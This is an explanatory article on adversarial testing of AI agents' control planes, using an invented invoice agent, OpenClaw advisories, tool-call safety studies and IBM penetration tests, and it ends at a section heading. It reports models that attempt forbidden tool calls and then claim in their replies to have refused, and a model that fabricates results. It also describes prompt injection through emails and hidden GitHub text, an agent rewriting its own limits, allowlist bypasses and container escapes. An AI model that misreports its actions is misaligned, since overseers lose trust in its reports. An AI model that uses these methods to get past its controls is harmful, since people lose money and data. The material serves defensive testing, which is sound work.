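# Adversarial testing of an AI agent's control plane during development

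## What an agent's control plane is

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as sending an email or running a command. The agent's control plane is the set of interfaces and stored settings that determine who can command it, what it may do, and how people watch it and stop it. The control plane includes accounts, credentials, permission files, approval screens, logs and off switches. Adversarial testing means attacking these parts during development, with the owner's permission, to find out whether an attacker could defeat them.

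### How an agent works

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or move money by itself. The software around it, the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and tracks the task's progress. The actions available to the model depend on its tools, which are functions such as "send an email" or "look up a supplier". Each tool has a description that the model reads and arguments that it fills in.

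An agent works in a loop, which *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes for agents that manage server infrastructure. The agent receives a goal, reasons over the text in its input, picks a tool and its arguments, observes the result, and repeats until it decides that it has met the goal. Tool results go back into the model's input, so an email that the agent fetched can influence what it does next. Because the model picks its tools while it runs, nobody can tell from the agent's code what it will do.

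In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in the agent's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. This is possible because models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the material they should only read. The *Security* page in the documentation for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, warns that web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs can all carry hostile instructions, even when only the owner can message the agent. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, and an injected instruction saved in those notes can outlast the conversation that introduced it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a separate attack, memory poisoning.

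In an invented example, a company's accounts department runs an invoice agent, which reads emails from suppliers and proposes payments. Staff manage it through an admin console. A tool list sets out the functions the agent can call. A policy file sets a payment limit of €10,000, and the harness rejects any proposal above it. Every other proposal waits in an approval queue until a clerk releases it. The agent works under its own service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person. A log records what the agent does, and a stop switch halts the agent.

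Most of the text the agent reads comes from strangers. If one of them writes that a supplier's bank details have changed and that an attached invoice is overdue, the model may well treat both claims as true. The limit, the queue and the other controls exist for that case.

### From routers to agents

"Control plane" is a networking term. A router's main job is to move packets of data according to rules. Engineers call the part that moves the packets the data plane, and the part that creates and distributes the rules the control plane. This account of the term's origin comes from *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) cites discussions of the separation from before 1998, in telephone signalling among other places. It also distinguishes the control plane, which decides how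 packets should travel, from a management plane, which monitors, configures and maintains the devices. Writers on agents have mostly dropped that distinction. A log viewer or a settings page would belong to the management plane in a network, but in agent security it usually counts as part of the control plane.

Cloud computing adopted the term for its administrative interfaces. In AWS's usage, the control plane creates, describes, changes, deletes and lists resources, and the data plane provides the service the customer is paying for. Launching a virtual server is a control-plane action because the software has to find a physical machine with room, allocate a network interface, prepare storage, generate credentials and add firewall rules. Once the server is running, it is part of the data plane. AWS deliberately keeps its data planes simple and expects failures to be more likely in the control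 planes, which are more complex. Control planes also issue credentials, which is relevant to security testing. AWS has since applied the distinction to agents. *Employing control planes in agentic environments* recommends a control plane for centrally managing agents that serve several customers, alongside an "application plane" for the business logic.

The analogy with routers fails in one important way. A packet does not ordinarily change the rules of the router it passes through, but text passing through an agent can do something close to that. Podala Narasimha argues that the old separation between data and control is lost in an agent unless the surrounding platform rebuilds it, because a log line that the agent reads can turn into a command that it executes with its own credentials. For the invoice agent, supplier emails are traffic, but a sentence in one of them becomes a command if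 the model follows it.

### Competing definitions

People who write about agent security agree that agents need a control plane but disagree about what it includes. The broadest account comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Its *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a draft open for review until July, defines the control plane as the "aggregate of control surfaces" through which an agent's owner keeps authority over the agent, rather than any single product, layer or service. These surfaces span the ten layers of agent systems set out in the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), from infrastructure at the bottom to governance and accountability at the top. A post also titled *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*, by the Alliance's chief executive, Reavis (2026), gives the scope as identity, authorisation, orchestration, runtime behaviour and trust. On this account, the control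 plane includes the checks that run while the agent works. The Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) specifies components for these checks, which intercept each action, evaluate it against policy, send it for approval or defer it, and issue a receipt.

Tran and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, define the control plane much more narrowly. Theirs writes and distributes policies but makes no decisions at runtime. Sidecars, small programs that sit beside each agent, make those decisions by intercepting everything the agent tries to do to the outside world. A sidecar can allow an action, refuse it, strip out sensitive data or refer it to a person. The control plane supplies what the sidecars need to decide, including access lists, sensitivity labels, risk thresholds and rules on the use of customers' personal data, and it sits in a trusted zone that the agents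 cannot reach. The design is modeled on SANE and Ethane, two network designs from 2006 and 2007 in which a central server held the policy and simple switches enforced it. But by Tran and colleagues' own account, SANE's central server made all the access-control decisions, so leaving runtime decisions out of the control plane is a design choice rather than something carried over from the earlier designs.

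Other designs put the boundary elsewhere. In *Brain API* (2026), the control plane contains the policy engine and the decision engine and produces the plan for each task, and the data plane only carries out the plan. The control plane in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) includes a governance layer that checks permissions and blocked commands before each tool call.

OpenClaw uses the term for a running server. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, divide the framework into seven components, and the easiest way to see how they fit together is to follow a message through them:

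1. The channel system connects messaging platforms such as Telegram and Slack. It checks the sender against an allowlist (a list of permitted senders, with everyone else refused) and passes the message on.
2. The Gateway, a server that receives commands for the agent, puts the message in a queue.
3. The agent runtime, which is OpenClaw's harness, assembles the model's input. It draws on the memory system for conversation history and on the plug-ins and skills system for add-on instructions.
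4. An LLM provider, either an outside company or a locally hosted model, returns the model's answer.
5. If the answer is a tool call, the runtime handles simple ones itself, such as reading a file. Commands for the user's machine go back through the Gateway to a local execution process, which compares the command with an allowlist, looks up whether it has approval, and runs it.

The Gateway both carries traffic and controls the system. It authenticates every connection, keeps the register of connected machines and manages commands waiting for approval. Suwansathit and colleagues call it both the control plane and the message broker, and OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* page describes a single connection type for control and transport. Older routers had a similar design; Haleplidis and colleagues observe that manufacturers usually built the control plane tightly into the device. Anyone who takes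 over the Gateway gets access to everything behind it, which matters for a framework that drew 470 security advisories between late January and mid-April 2026. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* page, someone must approve a new device before the Gateway issues it a token, although connections from the same machine can be approved automatically. There are few internal barriers after that. OpenClaw assumes one trusted operator per Gateway and advises people who do not trust each other to run separate ones.

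The definition of the control plane determines what gets tested. Under Tran and colleagues' boundary, a tester could confirm that the invoice agent's policy file holds the right limit, that only two administrators can change it and that every copy is up to date, and still miss a bug in the component that compares payments with the limit. Their boundary makes sense for designing a system but is too narrow for adversarial testing. The Alliance's definition is too broad, since "orchestration" and "trust" could cover nearly everything an agent does.

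From here on, the control plane means the interfaces and stored settings that determine who can command an agent, what it may do, and how people watch and stop it, including the checks that apply those settings while the agent runs. Each part is a control surface. The rest of the system, where the agent does its tasks, is the execution side. How the agent plans its work or phrases an email belongs to the execution side unless it changes who holds authority. The definition classifies functions rather than machines, so OpenClaw's Gateway can belong to both.

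### The control surfaces

Real systems name and group these parts in many ways. Eight kinds cover most of them.

| Control surface | What it determines | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Command interfaces | Who can give the agent tasks or change its state, and by what route | The admin console (and, if things go wrong, the supplier inbox) |
| Identities and credentials | Under whose name the agent acts, and what other systems accept from it | The service account |
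| Settings and policy | The limits that software applies to the agent's actions | The policy file with the €10,000 limit |
| Tool registry | Which functions the model can call at all | The tool list |
| Approvals | Which actions wait for a person, and what that person sees | The approval queue |
| Logs | What people can find out afterwards | The log |
| Stop and revocation | How people halt a run and withdraw the agent's access | The stop switch, and disabling the service account |
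| Updates | Which code, plug-ins and settings the next version runs with | The process that installs new releases |

A single connection can give access to most of what the table lists. The OpenClaw protocol, for example, uses one connection for groups of methods that handle secrets, configuration, software updates, plug-in management, device pairing, approvals, session control and audit records. Which of these a client can use depends on the role and scope it declares when it connects, and on how that declaration is checked.

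The surfaces also depend on each other, which a list doesn't show. If the stop switch is a button in the admin console, an attacker who locks staff out of the console has also disabled the switch. Updates are especially risky because a new release can replace any of the other seven surfaces. The log belongs on the list even though it can't prevent anything, because staff have little else to go on when a clerk needs to know whether last week's payments were genuine or someone has to decide whether to press the stop switch.

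### Borderline cases

Some parts of an agent look like controls but behave like ordinary text. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether a part would still have any effect if an attacker were influencing the model. The payment limit would, because the harness applies it whatever the model writes.

A system prompt, the standing text that the harness places at the start of the model's input, fails that check. The invoice agent's prompt might forbid payments to new suppliers, and the model would probably comply most of the time. OpenClaw calls such guardrails "soft guidance" and says hard enforcement comes from tool policy, approvals, sandboxing (running the agent's commands in an isolated environment) and allowlists. So the system prompt doesn't determine what the agent may do. But anyone who can change the prompt can command the agent, so the screen or file where they edit it is a control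 surface.

Some agents can also edit their own instruction files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* page describes a file called AGENTS.md, which holds the agent's operating instructions and enters its input at the start of every session. The file is in the agent's working directory, where its file tools operate by default. It has a section headed "Tools", but this doesn't affect which tools are available. The file does little to limit the agent, but it is very useful to an attacker as a route for commands, because any line the agent adds will be among its instructions in the next session. It is therefore part of the control plane, as a poorly guarded command interface.

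Long-term memory is harder to place. OpenClaw keeps a separate file for durable facts, decisions and summaries. A note in the invoice agent's memory that a supplier moved banks in March is working data on the execution side, even though a false note could misdirect a payment. If the harness looked up a note saying "always approve this supplier" and skipped the queue, that note would be policy. OpenClaw creates a record of this second kind when the owner approves a new sender. The framework writes the approval to a file in its credentials folder, outside the workspace, and later checks read it from there. The model receives both facts and instructions as text, so a planted "fact" can work as an order. Memory is on the execution side by design but can act as part of the control plane in practice, so its write path deserves the same scrutiny as a command interface.

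A second model that judges an agent's actions is part of the control plane, under the definition used here, if its verdict determines whether an action goes ahead. Tran and colleagues include such a judge in their sidecar but would place it outside the control plane. They argue for using one because fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved address but not from telling an approved contact too much. Separating the judge from the agent helps, but they concede that an attacker could manipulate the context the agent passes to the judge and so get it to permit an action it should have refused. The *Deterministic Control Plane* design avoids this problem by using ordinary code instead of a model for every governance component, but it can handle only what its rules can express. Tests should treat a judging model as a real control that will sometimes give the wrong answer.

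### Why a rule the agent can rewrite is weak

Tran and colleagues argue against relying on an agent to stop its own leaks, because an attacker who can manipulate the agent can also undermine that protection. The same argument applies to rules that another component enforces, if the agent can change those rules.

Suppose the invoice agent's service account can write to the policy file, perhaps because a developer wanted the agent to keep supplier settings up to date. If the agent could not change the file, the harness would reject a proposed payment of €60,000, whatever led the model to propose it. Because the agent can change the file, an attacker's email only has to get it to raise the limit to €100,000 and then propose the payment, both of which the agent can ordinarily do. The harness finds the payment under the limit and passes it along. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the log shows no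 refusal. The last defence is the clerk at the approval queue, who sees a payment that has passed the limit check.

A limit that the agent can rewrite is still better than none. It catches an overpayment caused by a misread decimal point, because that mistake doesn't change the policy file. It also adds a step to a prompt injection attack, but an injection that can make the agent send a payment can probably make it edit the file too.

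OpenClaw has had a flaw of this type. One of its tools let the model change the Gateway's configuration. The guard on that tool relied on a hand-maintained list of protected settings, which did not keep up as the configuration grew. According to OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, a compromised model could write unsafe settings that survived a restart.

Moving the rules to another folder does not by itself stop an agent from changing them. OpenClaw keeps its configuration and credentials outside the agent's workspace, but the workspace is only a default location, and file tools can still reach other parts of the machine unless the owner has turned on sandboxing. OpenClaw's guidance to owners is to treat anyone who can modify the configuration as a trusted operator. By that standard, an agent with write access to the configuration is also a trusted operator, whatever restrictions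 its system prompt contains. Protection has to come from the permissions of the account the agent runs under. An agent can still help change its rules if it only files a proposal and a person applies the change from an account the agent cannot use.

Write protection also doesn't stop an agent from bypassing the check. Tran and colleagues borrow Ethane's principle that a network policy is effective only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point. If the invoice agent's service account can log in to the bank directly, and one of its tools can run arbitrary commands, the agent can send a payment that the harness never compares with the €10,000 limit, even though the policy file is unchanged.

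## How testing the control plane differs from testing model outputs

Most safety testing of language models evaluates what the model writes. A tester sends a harmful request and judges whether the reply is a refusal. Control-plane testing checks what the surrounding system allows: whether a payment left the account, a setting changed, or a request without valid credentials was accepted. An agent can pass one test and fail the other on the same attack because its written reply and its tool calls are separate outputs.

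### One email, two results

Suppose an attacker poses as a real supplier and emails the invoice agent, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and that an invoice for €8,400 is overdue. Months earlier, someone in accounts added a shortcut to the approval queue so that payments to suppliers already on file go out without a clerk's approval. The shortcut checks the supplier's name but not the account number.

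The model calls the payment tool with the new account number. The amount, €8,400, is under the €10,000 limit and the name is on file, so the bank sends the money. The harness returns the result to the model, which then replies that it can't act on changed bank details until someone has confirmed them with the supplier. A tester who reads only the reply records a pass, even though the payment went through.

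A developer then repairs the shortcut so that it also compares account numbers, and the tester sends the same email again. This time the model replies that it has paid the invoice, but no money has left the account. The policy service, the part of the harness that checks each proposed payment, rejected the proposal because the account number didn't match the one on file. Both the reply and the bank balance are worth recording, since the model fell for the email and misinformed the staff, but only the balance shows whether the repair worked.

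Most differences between testing the control plane and testing model outputs follow from a difference in the test oracle, the rule that determines whether a test passed. For model outputs, the oracle is a judgement about text, which a person, a keyword filter or another model can make. For the control plane, the oracle checks for a change of state, or for a decision to allow or refuse a request.

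| | Testing model outputs | Testing the control plane |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model, with its training and its prompt | The accounts, rules, queues and services around the model |
| Attacker's input | Wording meant to change what the model does | Requests, credentials, settings and tool calls, sometimes with no model involved |
| Test oracle | A judgement on the reply | A change of state, or a decision to allow or refuse |
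| Repeatability | Varies from run to run, so the result is a rate | Mostly the same each time, so one failure is enough |
| Remedy | Retraining, a new prompt, a filter or another model | A change to code, permissions or configuration |

The remedies differ in reliability. The repaired shortcut will reject that account number every time, and the tester can keep the email as a permanent check. Adding a line to the system prompt that tells the model to verify bank details would only make the payment less likely. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured this effect across six models. When safety instructions were added to the system prompt, the share of GPT-5.2 runs with no forbidden attempts rose from 31% to 73%. That is a large improvement for a few sentences of text, but the model still attempted something forbidden in about one run in four.

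### How often words and actions diverge

Cartagena and Teixeira documented the kind of polite refusal shown in the example. They gave six models imitation tools from regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance, then tried to talk the models into misusing them. They scored the text and the tool calls separately, using ordinary code to check each call against a list of forbidden ones. Even with safety instructions, they found 219 runs in which the model attempted a forbidden call and then refused in its final reply, about 5% of runs in that condition. A prompt that encouraged tool use made this mismatch much more common in some models. Under that prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

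Newer work on smaller open models supports this. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 384 harmful requests, once in plain chat and once with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that make the tool call and then refuse in words. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in refusal behaviour appears as soon as the model can see a tool, before anyone instructs it to act. A good refusal score in chat is therefore weak evidence that the same model will refuse harmful requests inside the invoice agent.

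Scoring tool calls is a better way to test a model, but it doesn't test the control plane. Cartagena and Teixeira used imitation tools that returned all their data regardless of what the call specified, and scored what models attempted, whether or not a real system would have allowed it. One of Gupta and colleagues' rules flags a call if a required approval ticket is missing, blank or filled with something like "skip approval". An invented but plausible ticket number would satisfy that rule, but a working approval service would look the number up.

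Scoring tool calls also produces errors. Cartagena and Teixeira's rules flagged 3.8% of legitimate runs. And a model can appear safe just because it rarely uses tools. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models did about equally badly, with only 11% to 24% of runs free of forbidden attempts.

A test that measures only attempted calls can miss the effect of enforcement. In some runs, Cartagena and Teixeira added a layer that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. The models attempted forbidden calls at about the same rate with the layer as without it, although the experiment could have missed a drop smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points. But under the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points,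 depending on the model.

### Repetition and coverage

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so an attack that fails now may work later. If an attack has a 1% chance of success per try and the tries are independent, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

An attacker who only has to send emails can easily make a hundred tries.

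The tester has the reverse problem of estimating how high the success rate could be when no attack has worked yet. With a true rate of p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so 300 tries without a success put the 95% upper bound near 1%. By the previous calculation, an attacker with a 1% success rate per email has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in a hundred emails, and 300 clean tries do not rule that out. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a rate per try under about 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 clean tries to show.

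Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 in fees for roughly 17,500 runs. At that price 30,000 would cost around $200, so cost may not be an obstacle. The larger problem is that both calculations assume independent tries with the same chance of success, which real attacks don't have. The US standards agency NIST advises testing attacks over multiple attempts and adapting them to each new system. *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, a summary of NIST's experiments by the software company Weights & Biases, reports that repeating attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance on every try, two tries would already have reached 82%. So some attacks probably work nearly every time, while others almost never do. A bound from 300 runs of one email applies to that email, model and prompt, and is weak evidence about the next email a patient attacker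 would write.

One failure is enough to show that a control is flawed. If the admin console accepts a single request to raise the payment limit from someone without a valid login, an attacker can send the same request. The tester can report the finding without measuring a failure rate, and repeating the request hundreds of times would add almost nothing.

The tester needs a wide range of inputs. For the €10,000 limit, these would include a payment of exactly €10,000, one a cent higher, a negative amount, an amount in another currency, two payments of €6,000 for the same invoice, and a payment that arrives while the policy file is unreadable. Testing each input once is usually enough. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a rule in OpenClaw that blocked a command option by its full name but allowed an abbreviated form, a gap that repeated tests with the full name would not have exposed.

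This division has exceptions. Controls can behave differently from run to run when two requests arrive at the same moment or when one server still has an outdated policy, so timing tests also need repetition. Tests of a judging model inside the control plane need both repetition and varied inputs. Coverage has no counterpart to the 3/n bound. A tester who has tried 300 inputs without a failure can't calculate from that the probability that the next one is safe, because the inputs weren't a random sample of what an attacker might send.

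### Assuming the model is compromised

Penetration testers sometimes begin with one component already under the attacker's control and examine what the attacker could reach from there. They call this assumed breach. For an agent, the obvious component to give up is the model. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Attackers can sometimes make the model do what they want.
2. The agent's permissions therefore have to hold while the model is obeying an attacker.
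3. A test of those permissions should therefore supply the model's cooperation instead of trying to win it.

Strong evidence supports the opening premise. NIST helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better, but the argument holds even at a low success rate. At 0.5% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success.

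OpenClaw's developers start from the same premise. An OSV advisory says the model is "not a trusted principal" under the framework's security model, meaning its requests carry no authority of their own. VPN Central's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools* reports that the project tells operators to assume injected text can manipulate the agent.

Whether an agent needs permissions that hold even if the model is hostile depends on the stakes. An agent that only summarises public web pages may not need them. The invoice agent does, because its owner can't accept even one €60,000 payment to a stranger. One of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs shows why the model's own caution is a poor substitute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified a request as a jailbreak in its written reasoning, but then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user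 has permission" and tried to read four production secrets, including a database password. The enforcement layer was on in that run and blocked the reads. Without that layer, or if it had relied on the model's judgement, the calls would have succeeded.

Testers can simulate a model that cooperates with an attacker by replacing the model with a short script. The script issues the tool calls an attacker would want, such as a payment of €60,000, a payment to an unknown account or an edit to the policy file. The harness handles these calls as if a model had produced them. The script should have only the agent's service account and tools, because giving it an administrator's password would test a different attack.

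The main advantage of testing the control directly is that every run reaches it. In an end-to-end test, the control goes untested whenever the model refuses. Command R 7B, one of the models in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, so a tester using it to attack the payment limit would have learned nothing about the limit from the other 89%. Results from direct tests also stay valid when the owner changes models, which currently happens every few months.

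A serious objection to this approach is that a model's output is "itself a control signal", as Suwansathit and colleagues point out. On that view, the model helps govern the agent, and a test that replaces it with a script leaves out something essential. They add that a policy engine has no access to the intent behind a call. If an attacker gets the model to do something the policy permits, the engine receives a legitimate request and passes it on.

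Suppose a fraudster registers as a new supplier and sends an invoice for €8,400. The payment is under the limit, the account number matches the one on file, and a clerk releases the payment because the invoice looks ordinary. Every control has worked as specified, but the money is lost. An assumed-breach test would list this payment as permitted without examining it further.

Part of the objection is to the policy itself. A tester can report how much damage the permitted actions could do, and the owner can tighten the rules, for instance by holding the first payment to any new supplier until someone has phoned the supplier. Tighter rules can't remove all the risk, because an agent that can pay invoices can pay a false one. Cartagena and Teixeira also note that calls that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful sequence, which a rule that checks each call separately will miss.

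The remaining risk depends on whether the model, or the clerk, recognises a suspicious invoice, and no test of permissions measures that. Both kinds of test are needed because the assumed-breach test shows the most an attacker could do through a manipulated model, while repeated attacks on the real model indicate roughly how often the manipulation works. An owner who wants to raise the limit from €10,000 to €50,000 should know both.

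### What the OpenClaw advisories count

OpenClaw's security record is the largest public collection of flaws in a single agent framework. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted its 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the part of the system where each flaw occurred. The Gateway had the most, 121, including 7 of critical severity and 47 of high severity. The interfaces that receive messages from outside platforms had 119, and the rules for which commands may run had 77. The context window, meaning everything the model reads during a session, had 11.

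The counts don't show that flaws in the Gateway are eleven times as common as weaknesses in the model, partly because OpenClaw's security policy excludes attacks that consist only of prompt injection unless they also bypass a policy, authentication or sandbox boundary. An attack that gets the model to take a harmful but permitted action therefore doesn't qualify. The 11 advisories cover only the cases that qualified, so they are weak evidence of how often injection works.

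The counts also depend on where researchers looked. The advisories arrived in three waves: 73 from a coordinated audit up to 16 February, 150 more by the end of that month, and 247 in March and April. In a February snapshot of 190 advisories, the command rules had the most, with 46, and the Gateway had 40. By April the Gateway's total had tripled, while the command rules had dropped to third place. New code may explain some of this change, but most of it probably reflects where people had started to look. One design mistake can also produce many advisories, whereas prompt injection is a single weakness that no patch removes. Thirteen of the advisories describe the same error in checking senders' identities, which developers had repeated across different messaging platforms.

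*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) found a different distribution in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw. Of the 521 instances of security weakness it identified, access-control problems were again the largest category, at 35.3%, while injection made up 16.7%. The injection category includes ordinary failures to validate input as well as prompt injection, and the reports are users' and developers' concerns rather than confirmed vulnerabilities.

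According to the advisories, researchers found 54 critical or high-severity flaws in the Gateway of one popular framework in eleven weeks. Testers would have found few, if any, of these flaws by reading the model's replies.

### Agent tests that measure the model

Some tests of agents have "penetration testing" or "red teaming" in the title but mostly measure the model. Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, built a mock university information system from seven cooperating agents. They ran each of 13 attacks once on every combination of five models and two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI, for a total of 130 cases. The agents rejected 41.5% of the attacks overall, with rates of 52.3% on AutoGen and 30.8% on CrewAI.

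Those figures depend heavily on the oracle. Nguyen and Husain counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out or attempted any part of it, even if an outside safeguard blocked the attempt. They counted it as rejected if the agent declined, falsely said that it lacked the ability, or got stuck passing the task around. Under this rule, the €8,400 payment that the repaired policy service stopped would count as a successful attack. The rule is a reasonable way to measure whether a model goes along with an attack, but it doesn't show how many of the 76 successful attacks would have done damage or which controls would have stopped them.

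Several cases show the difference. With Grok 2 as the model, a CrewAI agent wrote and ran code to fetch cloud credentials, and the attempt failed only because the test system wasn't hosted on Google's cloud. In other runs, the same agent and model made up results, including the contents of an internal web page that didn't exist. A tester reading those replies would have reported a breach that hadn't happened. One of the 13 "attacks" was a request for a student's record, which Nguyen and Husain themselves describe as a legitimate baseline query. Whether answering it is a failure depends on who is logged in and what that person may see, and the reply doesn't include either fact.

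The sample is also too small to rank the models. The best rejected 12 of 26 attacks and the worst 10. The gap between the frameworks (34 of 65 attacks rejected versus 20 of 65) is more likely to be real, although both totals come from the same 13 attacks. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

PyRIT, a widely used open-source testing tool from Microsoft, has the same limit. It sends a model batches of hostile prompts, adapts them over several turns, scores the replies and logs everything. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) rates it highly for that work but reports that it can't observe which tools an agent actually called. PyRIT also doesn't track the agent's internal state, and any roles or permissions in its tests exist only in the wording of the prompts. It doesn't cover authentication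 bypass or network intrusion.

The Alliance's sample test plan has the same problem. It has 20 prompts for tool misuse, one of which tells the model to transfer $100 through a financial API, and a second model classifies each reply as a refusal or not. That second model would count the polite reply that followed the €8,400 payment as a successful defence. Twenty prompts are also too few to show that the attack success rate is below 5%, which is the plan's goal. Its illustrative results show no successes in 20 tries, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate at about 14%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take around 60 tries with no successes.

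As a partial remedy, the Cloud Security Alliance's companion article *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) recommends connecting the agent to monitoring that records its real tool calls, then comparing the model's replies with the agent's actions. For the invoice agent, that comparison would immediately expose the polite refusal. It would not detect an attacker who uses a forged login to send a request straight to the admin console, because that attack involves no prompt or reply.

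## What carries over from penetration testing and red-teaming

Penetration testing is much older than language-model agents, and most of its routine still applies to them. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) gives a widely used description, in which testers imitate real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. In the planning phase, they agree on goals and rules with the owner's managers. During discovery, they gather information and look for possible weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit those weaknesses, and when they succeed they usually return to discovery with more access. They write up their findings throughout the test.

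Red-teaming is a looser term than penetration testing. In ordinary security work, a red team uses a real adversary's tactics to test an organisation's defences. With language models, the term came to mean getting a model to produce harmful text. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), with Ken Huang as lead author, returns to something like the older meaning and defines red-teaming as simulating attacks to find exploitable weaknesses in agents. For agents, penetration testing and red-teaming now overlap so much that readers can infer little about what testers did from which term they used.

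In the guide, Huang lists eight kinds of expertise that testers can reuse, including application, network and software supply chain security, and social engineering. He counts four things as new: unpredictable behaviour that comes from combining planning with action, communication in free text, reasoning that is hard to inspect, and more places to attack. The Alliance's web page for the guide describes traditional red-teaming more dismissively, as insufficient for agents. Two tests at IBM give a fair idea of how much of the old expertise is still useful.

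### IBM's two penetration tests

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues describe tests their IBM Research team ran in 2025 on two proprietary agent products. The team wanted to know whether companies with strict coding standards and formal reviews avoid the flaws that researchers keep finding in open-source agents.

The first product helps developers fix bugs in code stored on GitHub, where people report bugs in threads called issues. When a developer puts a special tag on an issue, the assistant receives the whole thread and a copy of the project's code repository. One or more agents look for the faulty lines and suggest a fix, and a judging module picks one suggestion by majority vote or by asking a model. If the developer has turned on editing, other agents write candidate code changes, a judging model picks one, and a developer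 reviews it.

The team considered two attackers. A contributor can read the code and open issues but can't change the code, so they would write a malicious issue and wait for an owner to tag it. An owner can also plant files in a repository for the assistant to process. Either might target other people's repositories or the cloud servers that ran the assistant. The testers had the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a copy of the assistant in an isolated pre-production environment. They said this inside knowledge saved time, but that a determined outsider could have inferred much the same.

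A contributor's access was enough for both targets. When the error report in an issue contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report. An attacker could steer the fix it recommended by inventing an error and getting the assistant to edit its own copy of the code to match. The owner who tagged the issue might notice nothing, because GitHub's formatting can hide text from the displayed page, and the assistant read the raw text. Because the assistant was publicly available, attackers could also practise on their own repositories, and it posted detailed feedback when an attack failed.

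The testers attacked the servers through the assistant's terminal tool, which ran commands from an allowlist. The developers had compiled the list from commands that came up often in benchmark tests, left out those they considered dangerous, and banned certain options on the rest. But some of the permitted commands have little-known features that start other programs, and the developers had banned one risky option but not another that does much the same thing. The testers used these gaps to run commands of their own choosing. The container that should have isolated the assistant from other systems let them connect to an outside server and access internal cloud storage, which held copies of other repositories that used the assistant.

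The second product was a platform where users build chat agents from ready-made tools and publish them at a public address. The attacker was an ordinary user of the design interface, and the team asked whether that user could get beyond the space meant for the agent. They excluded attacks that only involve building a malicious agent, since those require no flaw in the platform.

Two features let them do so. The first was a Python interpreter that the model could use. When the testers asked for code that would connect the server to a machine of theirs, the model output a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it. The second was a builder for custom tools, with a debugging screen where users could run their own code directly. No model was involved in that step, so refusal training could not have prevented it. Both features ran in a container that did not restrict outgoing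 connections and held security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Its storage also persisted between sessions, so one user might find what another had left there.

Afterwards, the testers asked the developers what protection they had relied on. The GitHub team answered that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but that user couldn't fully see the text they were consenting to. The team had also relied on lists of command patterns. The software skipped the check for banned commands once a command matched the allowlist, so the testers could attach a banned command to a permitted one. The developers had also assumed that cloud infrastructure would be safe for an agent because it had safely hosted ordinary applications. Its monitoring didn't flag the attack, because the malicious actions came from a trusted internal service rather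 than an outside address. Eykholt and colleagues call an agent in this position a controllable insider.

The agent-building platform's developers kept restrictions light because it was a playground, and they assumed users would add safeguards before putting an agent into production. But users can't fix the isolation of a container that the platform runs for them.

Most of these flaws, including incomplete command lists, unrestricted outgoing connections and sensitive files left on a server, would be familiar to any penetration tester, and testers found them by old methods. The assistant's trust in a false error report is specific to agents, and it mattered mainly because it let someone with no account on the server reach the older kinds of flaws. The two products show that formal review can leave basic flaws in place, but they are too small a sample to show how proprietary agents compare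 with open-source ones in general.

The team examined OpenClaw's code in February 2026 to see whether agent security had improved. They found several layers of protection, mostly allowlists and containers. But the rules were set at the global, agent, session and tool levels, and their order of precedence was complicated enough that owners could weaken a protection by accident.

### Failures that recur

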